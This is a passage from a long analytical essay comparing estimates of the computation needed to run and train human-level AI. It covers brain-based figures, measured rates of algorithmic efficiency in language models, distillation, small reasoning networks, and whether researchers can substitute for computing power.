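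The result is for a program that imitates neurons. Byrnes expects that programming the brain's method directly would cut the computation by a further factor of 100, so he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. An RTX 4090 peaks at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is about fast enough even without that reduction.

A computer engineer who commented on the essay got a much higher figure from similar anatomy. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a computer that must update every connection 1,000 times a second, for a total of 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the update rate. Byrnes counts only the spikes that occur, at most one per second at an average synapse, whereas the engineer also counts updates when there is no spike. A program could in principle skip those updates, but graphics cards do this poorly.

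### Ten gigabytes, or a hundred

Byrnes's figure for memory is more surprising. He thinks an adult brain stores only about 10 GB of information, which works out at roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He gets there by comparison with GPT-3:

1. GPT-3's parameters take up 700 GB at four bytes each, and he guesses that engineers could compress them to 100 GB without much loss.
2. He guesses that GPT-3 still knows a hundred times as much as any one person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's share is then 1 GB.
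3. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex holds about 10 GB.

As a check, 100 bits a second for 25 years also comes to 10 GB.

Two of the three steps are guesses. A commenter also objected that the argument assumes its conclusion, because it treats a 2022 language model as already storing everything that human-level language requires, and the amount required is the hardest part of the question. Byrnes asked critics what the missing information would be. He argued that existing programs for speech, vision and movement are small, so those skills can't account for hundreds of gigabytes.

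In June 2024 Byrnes revised the figure after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Well-compressed text of that length takes around 3 GB, but Peek could also memorise telephone directories, which compress badly, and he may have stored much more than the words themselves. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with "at most about 100 GB".

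He said that this hardly changed his overall view, but the difference matters for a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which is easily enough for 10 GB but not for 100 GB. A gaming PC could keep the rest in its ordinary memory, but the card can read that memory at only about 30 GB a second, compared with about 1,000 GB a second for its own. A mind near the top of the revised range would have to run mostly on a small part of its knowledge and fetch the rest occasionally.

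Byrnes thinks human thought works like that anyway. If a friend shows someone a painting and asks what it resembles, the person may think of nothing until the friend mentions a cartoon from their schooldays, and then see the likeness at once. A brain that searched everything it knew several times a second would not need the hint. With 10 GB of knowledge, the card could read all of it a hundred times a second, which Byrnes considers plenty.

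Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that one RTX 4090 is enough at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC of 2033 is enough at a fifth of human speed or better. These figures assume that the method has been widely known for three years. They don't estimate how likely anyone is to find it soon, and Byrnes expects it to need important new ideas, a view he developed in 2025. His main worry was that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and use brute force instead.

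### Cannell's objection and the Metaculus median

Cannell accepted 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second as the better median estimate, but argued that a graphics card would need far more operations per second than that. A card reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros, and a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. He estimated that the card would have to process ten times as many entries as there are synapses, a hundred times a second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

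The other way is to fetch only the connections in use. Cannell estimates that this takes about one byte per operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and one card can fetch 10¹² bytes a second. Running a brain-sized network would therefore take about 100 cards. Training one would take about 1,000, again because of memory rather than arithmetic.

Byrnes answered that the network needn't be brain-sized if the brain stores so little. Cannell replied that compact storage requires more computation. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it must use all its parameters to work out the colour of a single point. A program with a large, well-organised table can look up the same point in a few steps. In his view the brain is like the table, so compressing its 10¹⁴ synapses into a few gigabytes would make it much slower to run.

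To test this, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He treated one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, which takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, as roughly one thought. He assumed that the brain's language areas account for a tenth of its 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, which gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. If Cannell were right, the brain should have used less computation than GPT-3.

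But his count for GPT-3 is too low. At six operations per parameter, the pass takes about 10¹² FLOP, which cuts the advantage to a factor of three. Cannell added that the advantage disappears if the whole brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth as much text. Nobody knows whether a pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought, so a factor of three either way proves little. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that compact storage makes thinking take hundreds of times more computation.

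Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after hearing from Cannell. In 2024 he conceded that a mind may need far more capacity than its useful knowledge takes up, because while learning it must track many possible explanations that turn out to be wrong. He guesses that this extra capacity matters less than 1 per cent of the time.

Other forecasters expected a much larger requirement. The median forecast from 108 people on the prediction website Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers this at least 3,000 times too high. He speculates that the forecasters were picturing an enormous language model that passes the site's test by brute force, and notes that the test is much easier than his own standard. In the site's discussion, he found only one specific argument for such high numbers, based on the Landauer limit.

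The table converts the estimates into graphics cards. It uses the RTX 4090's peak speed on 32-bit numbers and ignores memory.

| Estimate | FLOP/s to run | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | about 1 |
| Carlsmith, central judgement | 10¹⁵ | 12 |
| Cotra, typical value | 10¹⁶ | 120 |
| Cannell, with full tables | 10¹⁷ | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3,600 |

All of these are far below the 100,000 cards used here to represent a large AI data centre of 2026. People whose estimates of the requirement differed by a factor of 3,000 could therefore still agree that the largest computers are fast enough to run a human-level mind, while disagreeing about whether an ordinary person's computer is fast enough.

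### Twenty lifetimes of difference, or millions

Karnofsky puts the computation needed to train an AI at several hundred million times that needed to run it for a year, while Byrnes puts the ratio for a person at about twenty. Cotra's formula shows how Karnofsky's figure could be so much larger. With 10¹³ training examples of one second each, training takes as much computation as running the system for about 300,000 years. With examples of an hour each, training takes as much as about a billion years of running. Karnofsky's figure lies between the two.

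According to Byrnes, Shulman explains the low human figure by saying that people stop learning too early. DeepMind found in 2022 that training data should grow along with a model's size. By that rule, a network as large as the brain should train for millions of years. Early humans died long before that, so evolution could produce a large brain but could give it very little training. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's real storage capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, and he sees no reason why a rule fitted to language models should hold for the cortex.

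If the human ratio applied to AI and one card were enough to run it, 1,000 cards could do twenty years of learning in about a week, provided the work divided up well. With Karnofsky's ratio, the same cards would need several hundred thousand years. Byrnes doubts that such a training requirement would keep ordinary people from getting the technology for long, because somebody would eventually leak a trained model, and adapting one takes far less computation than training one from scratch.

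## 2024 to 2026: how much less computation the same result now needs

Developers need less computation every year to train a language model as good as an earlier one. Most estimates of the yearly reduction are several-fold, and one is as high as sixtyfold. At such rates, a computer that was far too slow to train a given model in 2023 could be fast enough a few years later. But much of the reduction seems to occur only in large training runs, and some of it comes from small models that learned from much larger ones.

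### How researchers measure the saving

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency in language models by estimating how much less computation newer methods need for the same performance, much as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. Most estimates also count the effect of better training data, so "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

Researchers estimate how fast the required compute falls each year in two main ways. They can pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fit a line through those models. This requires few assumptions, but the line is often fitted to only a handful of models. Or they can fit a formula to many models, which uses more of the data but gives wrong answers if the formula is wrong.

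Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and his colleagues treated each parameter and token as worth more each year, and found the rate of improvement that best fit the models' actual losses. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of about sixfold to less than twofold. The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet over seven years was equivalent to 1.7-fold a year.

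Extrapolated over nine years, the trend gives about a 22,000-fold reduction in computation. But Ho and colleagues had no direct example of even a 10,000-fold reduction in their data. They also say they have no compelling evidence that an extremely small model, trained with every modern improvement, can match a much larger one. The claim that old computers suffice depends on such a model being possible.

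### From three times a year to sixty

The 2024 estimate measures how well models predict text, which is a narrow measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They assumed that a model's capability, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

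*k* measures how much capability improves with more computation, and *b* measures how good the methods and data are. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Small errors in *k* change the result a lot because *k* is in the exponent, and only three families of models had enough data to estimate it. The estimated savings are fourfold a year for one family, fivefold for another and twentyfold for the third. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold.

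*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the computation needed for a given capability is falling. Aaron Scher, who works at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky made his remark about the 286, fitted a trend line for each of a dozen levels of capability. The median line falls 16-fold a year. The average, weighted by how much he trusted each line, falls 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. After taking other research into account, he estimates a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

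The figure of 60 depends heavily on one level, where the line falls 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of computation to train, was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody had made a tenfold improvement in algorithms that week. The line still falls more than 3,000-fold a year without Grok 3, but leaving out the whole level cuts the weighted average to about 25-fold.

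Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to know how fast other developers catch up with a result once somebody has achieved it. Unlike the first developer, these developers know the result is possible, may have heard how it was done, and can often use the leading model to help train their own. Scher's figures also reflect some of the gains from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, while the 2024 paper deliberately left these gains out.

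Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, agreed in a comment that threefold is too low for catching up. But he thought Scher's method overestimates the rate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which improves their results for the same training but takes more computation to run. The two men's forecasts were still fairly close. For one high level of capability, Scher expected a 20-fold saving in the year to September 2026, and Shah expected about 13-fold.

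Differences between companies also make progress harder to measure. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 paper, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies up to 61-fold between developers, while the improvements they all share reduced it only 7.5-fold over the period studied. A trend line from an inefficient company's model to an efficient company's model may therefore show little about progress over time. The formulas have a similar weakness. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, admits that his 2024 formula treated all developers as equally efficient at any given date. He calls one critic's argument that this could have greatly inflated the rate "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

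| Estimate | What stays fixed | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on standard texts | about 3-fold | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined score on many tests | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | average score on ten tests, for developers catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own guess, for Epoch AI | capability, counting all training | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

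The estimates in advice to governments are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly saving in computation at 2-fold to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) puts it at 3-fold to 60-fold. The latter also warns that controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer card could train a dangerous model.

These estimates are all for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given test score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for some of that, and better algorithms for about 3-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that this 3-fold rate nearly matches the 2024 estimate for training.

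### Savings that appear only in large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind a 22,000-fold reduction in computation. They trained small transformers with one modern improvement removed at a time, and measured how much more computation each network needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced computation by less than twofold. They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. All the tested improvements together, including the change from LSTM to transformer, reduced computation 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

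The researchers then trained both types of network at several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for notable training runs in 2023, the savings since 2012 are:

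- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide compute between model size and data
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The total saving is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two items make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, and both save more at larger scales, just as better pruning helps a chess program more the further ahead it searches. In a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only 20-fold. By comparison, hardware that doubles in speed every two years improves 32-fold in a decade.

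The 1995 home computer, at 10⁸ FLOP/s, takes just over three years to perform 10¹⁶ FLOP. With a 20-fold saving, it could learn in that time what would have taken about 60 years with the methods of 2012, and with a 22,000-fold saving, what would have taken 70,000 years. Roadrunner, the 2008 supercomputer, performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so it would get the full saving of several thousand-fold, more than a hundred times what the home computer would get from the same decade of research.

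When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of improvement also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that uses more computation each year to train a larger transformer, without changing its algorithm. Its efficiency seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with size, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

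According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how best to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data as well as methods. They combined training methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it only about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selected text helps small models most, because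 large models have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. If so, better data is one improvement that favours small computers, though people needed large ones to collect and filter the text.

A researcher with a small computer may also miss the best ideas, because a new method that helps only in large runs looks unremarkable or even harmful in small ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the largest had needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. This is further evidence against the strongest version of the claim.

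The 20-fold saving at 10¹⁶ FLOP is weaker evidence about what a small computer could do with the best possible method, because the field was mostly not looking for methods that work well with little computing power. Researchers at large companies knew they would soon have more of it, so they had little reason to look. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if computing power stopped growing, people might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

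### Training GPT-4 on Roadrunner

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It did not publish the training compute, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Roadrunner would take 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 630 years, to do that much computation. The table shows how long it would take to train an equally good model after three more years of progress.

| Saving per year | Saving after three years | Time on Roadrunner |
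|---|---|---|
| none | none | 630 years |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 9-fold | 68 years |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 27-fold | 23 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 216-fold | 3 years |
| 16-fold (Scher, median) | 4,096-fold | 8 weeks |
| 60-fold (Scher, weighted average) | 216,000-fold | 1 day |

The last row is hard to believe. In a day, Roadrunner performs less than a three-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and nobody has shown a model near GPT-4's level that was trained with so little. Scher's data suggest a lower rate in this case. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on his scale, and the line for models scoring at least 20 falls 8.6-fold a year between March 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, Roadrunner would need about a year.

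If the middle estimates are right, Roadrunner, a supercomputer from 2008, could therefore train a model like GPT-4 within a few years using today's methods and data. This supports the mildest version of the claim, though GPT-4 was not superhuman in general. Training on a home computer would still be impractical. The 1995 home computer is ten million times slower than Roadrunner, so a training run that takes Roadrunner three years would take it 30 million years.

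### Running a recent model on a home computer

Old computers are much better at running a model than at training one. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them, called active parameters, for each token. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 6 × 10⁹ FLOP, which would take the 1995 home computer a minute. A one-page answer of 400 tokens would take almost seven hours. If the model first wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would take a week.

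Memory is a greater obstacle. The computer has to store all 30 billion parameters, because computing the next token could require any of them. Even compressed to half a byte each, they fill 15 GB, about 1,500 times the computer's memory and 15 times its hard disk.

Scher compares this model with Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had released seven and a half months earlier. The newer model does better on the tests he compared, took about a tenth as much computation to train, and uses about 1/24 as many operations per token. But it writes so many more tokens that it costs more to run overall, so it saves less computation in use than you would expect from the parameter counts. Training it still took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 250 million years on the 1995 computer.

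In December 2024, the company EXO Labs ran much smaller language models on a real 1990s computer, a 350 MHz Pentium II with 128 MB of memory and Windows 98. A model with 260,000 parameters produced about 39 tokens a second, and one with 15 million produced about one. Both can write simple children's stories and little else. The larger one needs about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP per token, so the program performed less than one operation for every ten clock ticks. At the same number of operations per tick, a 90 MHz Pentium would need more than ten minutes for each of Qwen's tokens, even if it had enough memory.

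Modern methods can also improve an old network without making it larger. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer training techniques and a network of the same size. He cut the error rate by 60 per cent, according to Ho and colleagues, but the network could still only read digits.

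In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one modern gaming card with the best models of any kind. According to the copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, one RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models of at most 40 billion parameters that matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. Even so, the result supports Byrnes's view that one card has enough computing power to run a very capable mind, though it is not evidence about whether one card could train such a mind.

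### Small models that learn from large ones

One reason small models have become so good is distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). In ordinary training, a language model is shown only which token came next in a text. A teacher can supply a probability for every token that might have come next, so the student learns more from each example. From "the cat sat on the mat", it also learns that "sofa" would have been quite likely in place of "mat" and "theorem" very unlikely. Developers can also have the teacher write explanations, worked solutions or whole new texts for the student to learn from.

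An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and its training took only 3 per cent as much computation. That is a more than 30-fold reduction if one counts only DistilBERT's training. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and training both took 103 per cent of the computation used for BERT alone.

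Researchers usually count only the student's training compute. If someone distilled GPT-4 with the same 3 per cent, training the student would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 19 years on Roadrunner, but training the teacher would already have taken 630 years. Nobody had a teacher in 1995 or 2008, so someone would have had to train one first. Distillation also doesn't help the most advanced developers reach a new level with the same computation, because the teacher must already have reached that level.

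All the small models above depend to some degree on larger ones. Alibaba's engineers report using larger Qwen3 models to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B late in its training. Even the story-writing models on the Windows 98 computer were trained on stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

How much distillation matters depends on the question. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate excludes models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to relate a model's ability to the computation in its own final training run. Scher included such models because developers who are catching up will normally have access to better models and use them. Including them is reasonable for estimating how soon others can copy a result, but it underestimates the computation needed to achieve that result the first time.

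Distilled models are still evidence about how much computation it takes to run a model, because they run without the larger models used to train them. If a distilled model runs on one graphics card, that card is fast enough for what the model can do, however much computation went into producing it.

### A tiny network that solves puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model avoids the problem of distillation because it was trained on puzzles, without using a larger model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced it in *Less is More* (2025). It has about 7 million parameters, some 25,000 times fewer than GPT-3. She tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

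The network starts with a guess at the answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle and its current guess, and then uses the notes to improve the guess. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisers of a contest on these puzzles, gives the network's score as 45 per cent. A predecessor with 27 million parameters had scored 40 per cent. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) describes that earlier result as better than those of many commercial language models.

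The design resembles what Yudkowsky suggested in 2002, because it uses a small network many times where a brain might need a large one once. At one byte per parameter, the network takes up 7 MB, which would just fit in the memory of a typical home computer of 1995. Processing a full-sized grid of 900 cells would take that computer more than an hour, since even with only two passes over the grid in each of 16 cycles, the network needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

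The Tiny Recursive Model shows that one kind of reasoning needs much less memory than people had assumed. But the puzzles require almost no knowledge of the world, and the model's score fell to 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles.

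## 2025 and 2026: whether large language models count against the claim

The models with the broadest abilities are still very large, and they keep improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on METR's software and research tasks. AI companies also report that their models now speed up the companies' own research.

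Training such models takes an enormous amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and they describe models of that size as only near the frontier. The leading models of 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, based on figures in Barnett's (2025) *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. A training run of that size would take Roadrunner 300 to 3,000 years.

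The method that finally produced broad abilities needs data centres, but this doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs far less computation. People still disagree about how likely such a method is to exist, and whether anyone could find it without the data centres.

### Byrnes's case for a cheaper algorithm

Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models are an expensive workaround for a learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet. He didn't expect them ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human intervention, however much developers enlarged or refined them. Groups of people do this without outside help, so some algorithm can do it.

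Byrnes bases his view that this algorithm is fairly simple on the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks it runs more or less a single algorithm that learns from scratch. The genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body, so the design can't be very long. Humans have evolved little since their lineage split from that of chimpanzees, yet they went on to invent farming, science and computers with the same brain.

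Byrnes's argument requires only that language models be much less efficient than the brain, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about evolution requires the brain's own algorithm to be inefficient.

Byrnes thinks they are because they learn mainly by imitating text. Imitation gives quick results, but he thinks it leaves unclear how to improve a model much beyond what people already know. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a language created a sign language with its own grammar, but Byrnes expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which had to learn from scratch, but needed little further work to go from a skilled player's level to far beyond it.

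Byrnes had already estimated that one gaming card could probably run a human-level AI. He now added that one card might also be enough to train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2 × 10²² FLOP. The table shows how long this would take at peak speed, ignoring memory. The peak speed of an H100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip, is taken as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

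| Machine | Time for 2 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| Ten H100 chips | 23 days |
| Roadrunner (2008) | under 8 months |
| One RTX 4090, 8-bit numbers | about a year |
| One RTX 4090, 32-bit numbers | nearly 8 years |
| Home computer of 1995 | 6 million years |

Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish training in a couple of weeks. If he is right, the world's fastest computer of 2008 was fast enough to train and run a human-level mind, but training one on a home computer of 1995 would still have been hopeless.

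He also expects that getting from the first impressive version of such an AI to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years spread over at most two years. He guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows.

Byrnes had not changed his mind by July 2026, when he added a note about the popular view that language models improve through a long series of algorithmic advances, worth many orders of magnitude over the years. He called this view somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he thinks it reflects the models' reliance on data and computation, and so would not apply to a brain-like AI.

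### The missing algorithm

Byrnes's critics pointed out that nothing yet shows such an algorithm is near. Neuroscience is an old field, but it hasn't found the brain's main algorithm, if there is one. A commenter on his essay said that if language models turned out to be a dead end, he would see no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years.

According to Byrnes, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that come with some of them are toy models of no practical use. He says a correct and complete theory would give a simulation that could do what people do. So the best evidence for the algorithm is still the brain, which shows that such an algorithm exists but not that a person could write it down soon.

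He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a sudden breakthrough that people could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, whose proof might look elegant once somebody finds it. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time, but they don't make it more likely that a simple algorithm for superhuman AI exists.

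Another commenter gave the falling cost of computation as a reason to expect progress anyway. A person's brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and in 2025 that much computation cost about $200,000. He expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years, so that many researchers could afford experiments on that scale. But he thought the chance of AGI within ten years was only about 20 per cent if progress with language models stalled. His opponent asked why one lifetime should be the right amount, given that evolution had taken so many.

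Others doubted that the brain is simple. One reader thought it incoherent to infer a simple core of intelligence from an organ messier than a language model. Byrnes could answer that a short set of genetic instructions can build a very complicated organ, and that the instructions are what a programmer would need. But a commenter suspected that parts of the algorithm lie outside the genes and take shape only as the brain develops. If so, counting genes would understate how much there is to discover.

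Another possibility is that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. A commenter who had worked on models of the brain suggested that language models mainly lack counterparts to the brain regions beneath the cortex. AGI might then be a language model with a few additions, and its computing requirements would start from those of today's models. Another commenter pointed out that several quite different designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. One reply was that all these designs may share a limitation of the whole approach. Both explanations fit the evidence, because the designs that match the transformer all come from people working on the same kind of problem with the same kind of training.

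Byrnes's claim about imitation is less secure than his claim about the cortex. Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as formal proofs, so the models can learn from success as well as from human examples. A commenter on the essay thought this training could enable them to solve problems that people currently can't. Byrnes had considered this kind of training and did not think it would be enough.

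François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has said that OpenAI set the field back by five to ten years, because leading laboratories stopped publishing and language models attracted nearly all the attention. If he is right, that helps explain why alternatives have made so little progress, and the lack of a rival is weaker evidence that none is possible. But with so few people looking for one, finding it could also take a long time.

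### How much computation it takes to find an algorithm

An algorithm that needs little computation might still take a great deal of computation to discover. Barnett, who works at MIRI with Scher, tested this by listing 36 improvements that developers had used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the computation used in every experiment reported in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware.

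The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Roadrunner could have done them in about eleven hours, even though the change to transformers accounts for most of the saving that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The 1995 home computer would have needed more than 12,000 years.

Nine of the 36 improvements needed hardly any computation. Many of these are faster ways to do exactly the same calculation, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that they work. But they may need a lot of hardware for a short time. One method for spreading a model across many chips used machines with a combined speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about fifty times the speed of Roadrunner.

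Barnett then found that researchers could still have developed about half of the improvements with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that limiting computing power is unlikely, on its own, to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These figures leave out failed experiments, the work of earlier researchers, and most of the later tests of whether a method still works in a large model. Those tests can take much more computation than the original paper's experiments. The computation per improvement is also rising. Excluding improvements that needed almost none, it grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical improvement will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s by 2028.

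Researchers with modest computers could propose many of the important ideas for language models, but they could not necessarily show how much those ideas helped at scale. This limit matters less for a method like the one Byrnes imagines, because if an algorithm is supposed to train and run on one card, its inventor can test it there at full size.

### Whether researchers can replace computers

AI systems may soon do much of this research themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether many AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of computing power. If so, companies could keep finding better algorithms, faster and faster, on the hardware they already have.

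The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which companies increase computation per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation. If σ is above one, computation and researchers are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below one, they are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back progress. If σ is zero, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers but no more computation makes no faster progress.

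Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 data points that each cover one company in one year. They estimated σ from

ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of computation. This gave σ = 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computation.

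But a researcher in 2024 needed bigger experiments than one in 2016, because the models had grown. An alternative version therefore replaces raw computation with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, even though each FLOP had become much cheaper. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

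Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data | σ with raw computation | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is a generous description of the raw-computation results, since 0.89 is slightly below one and would make the two inputs complements there too.

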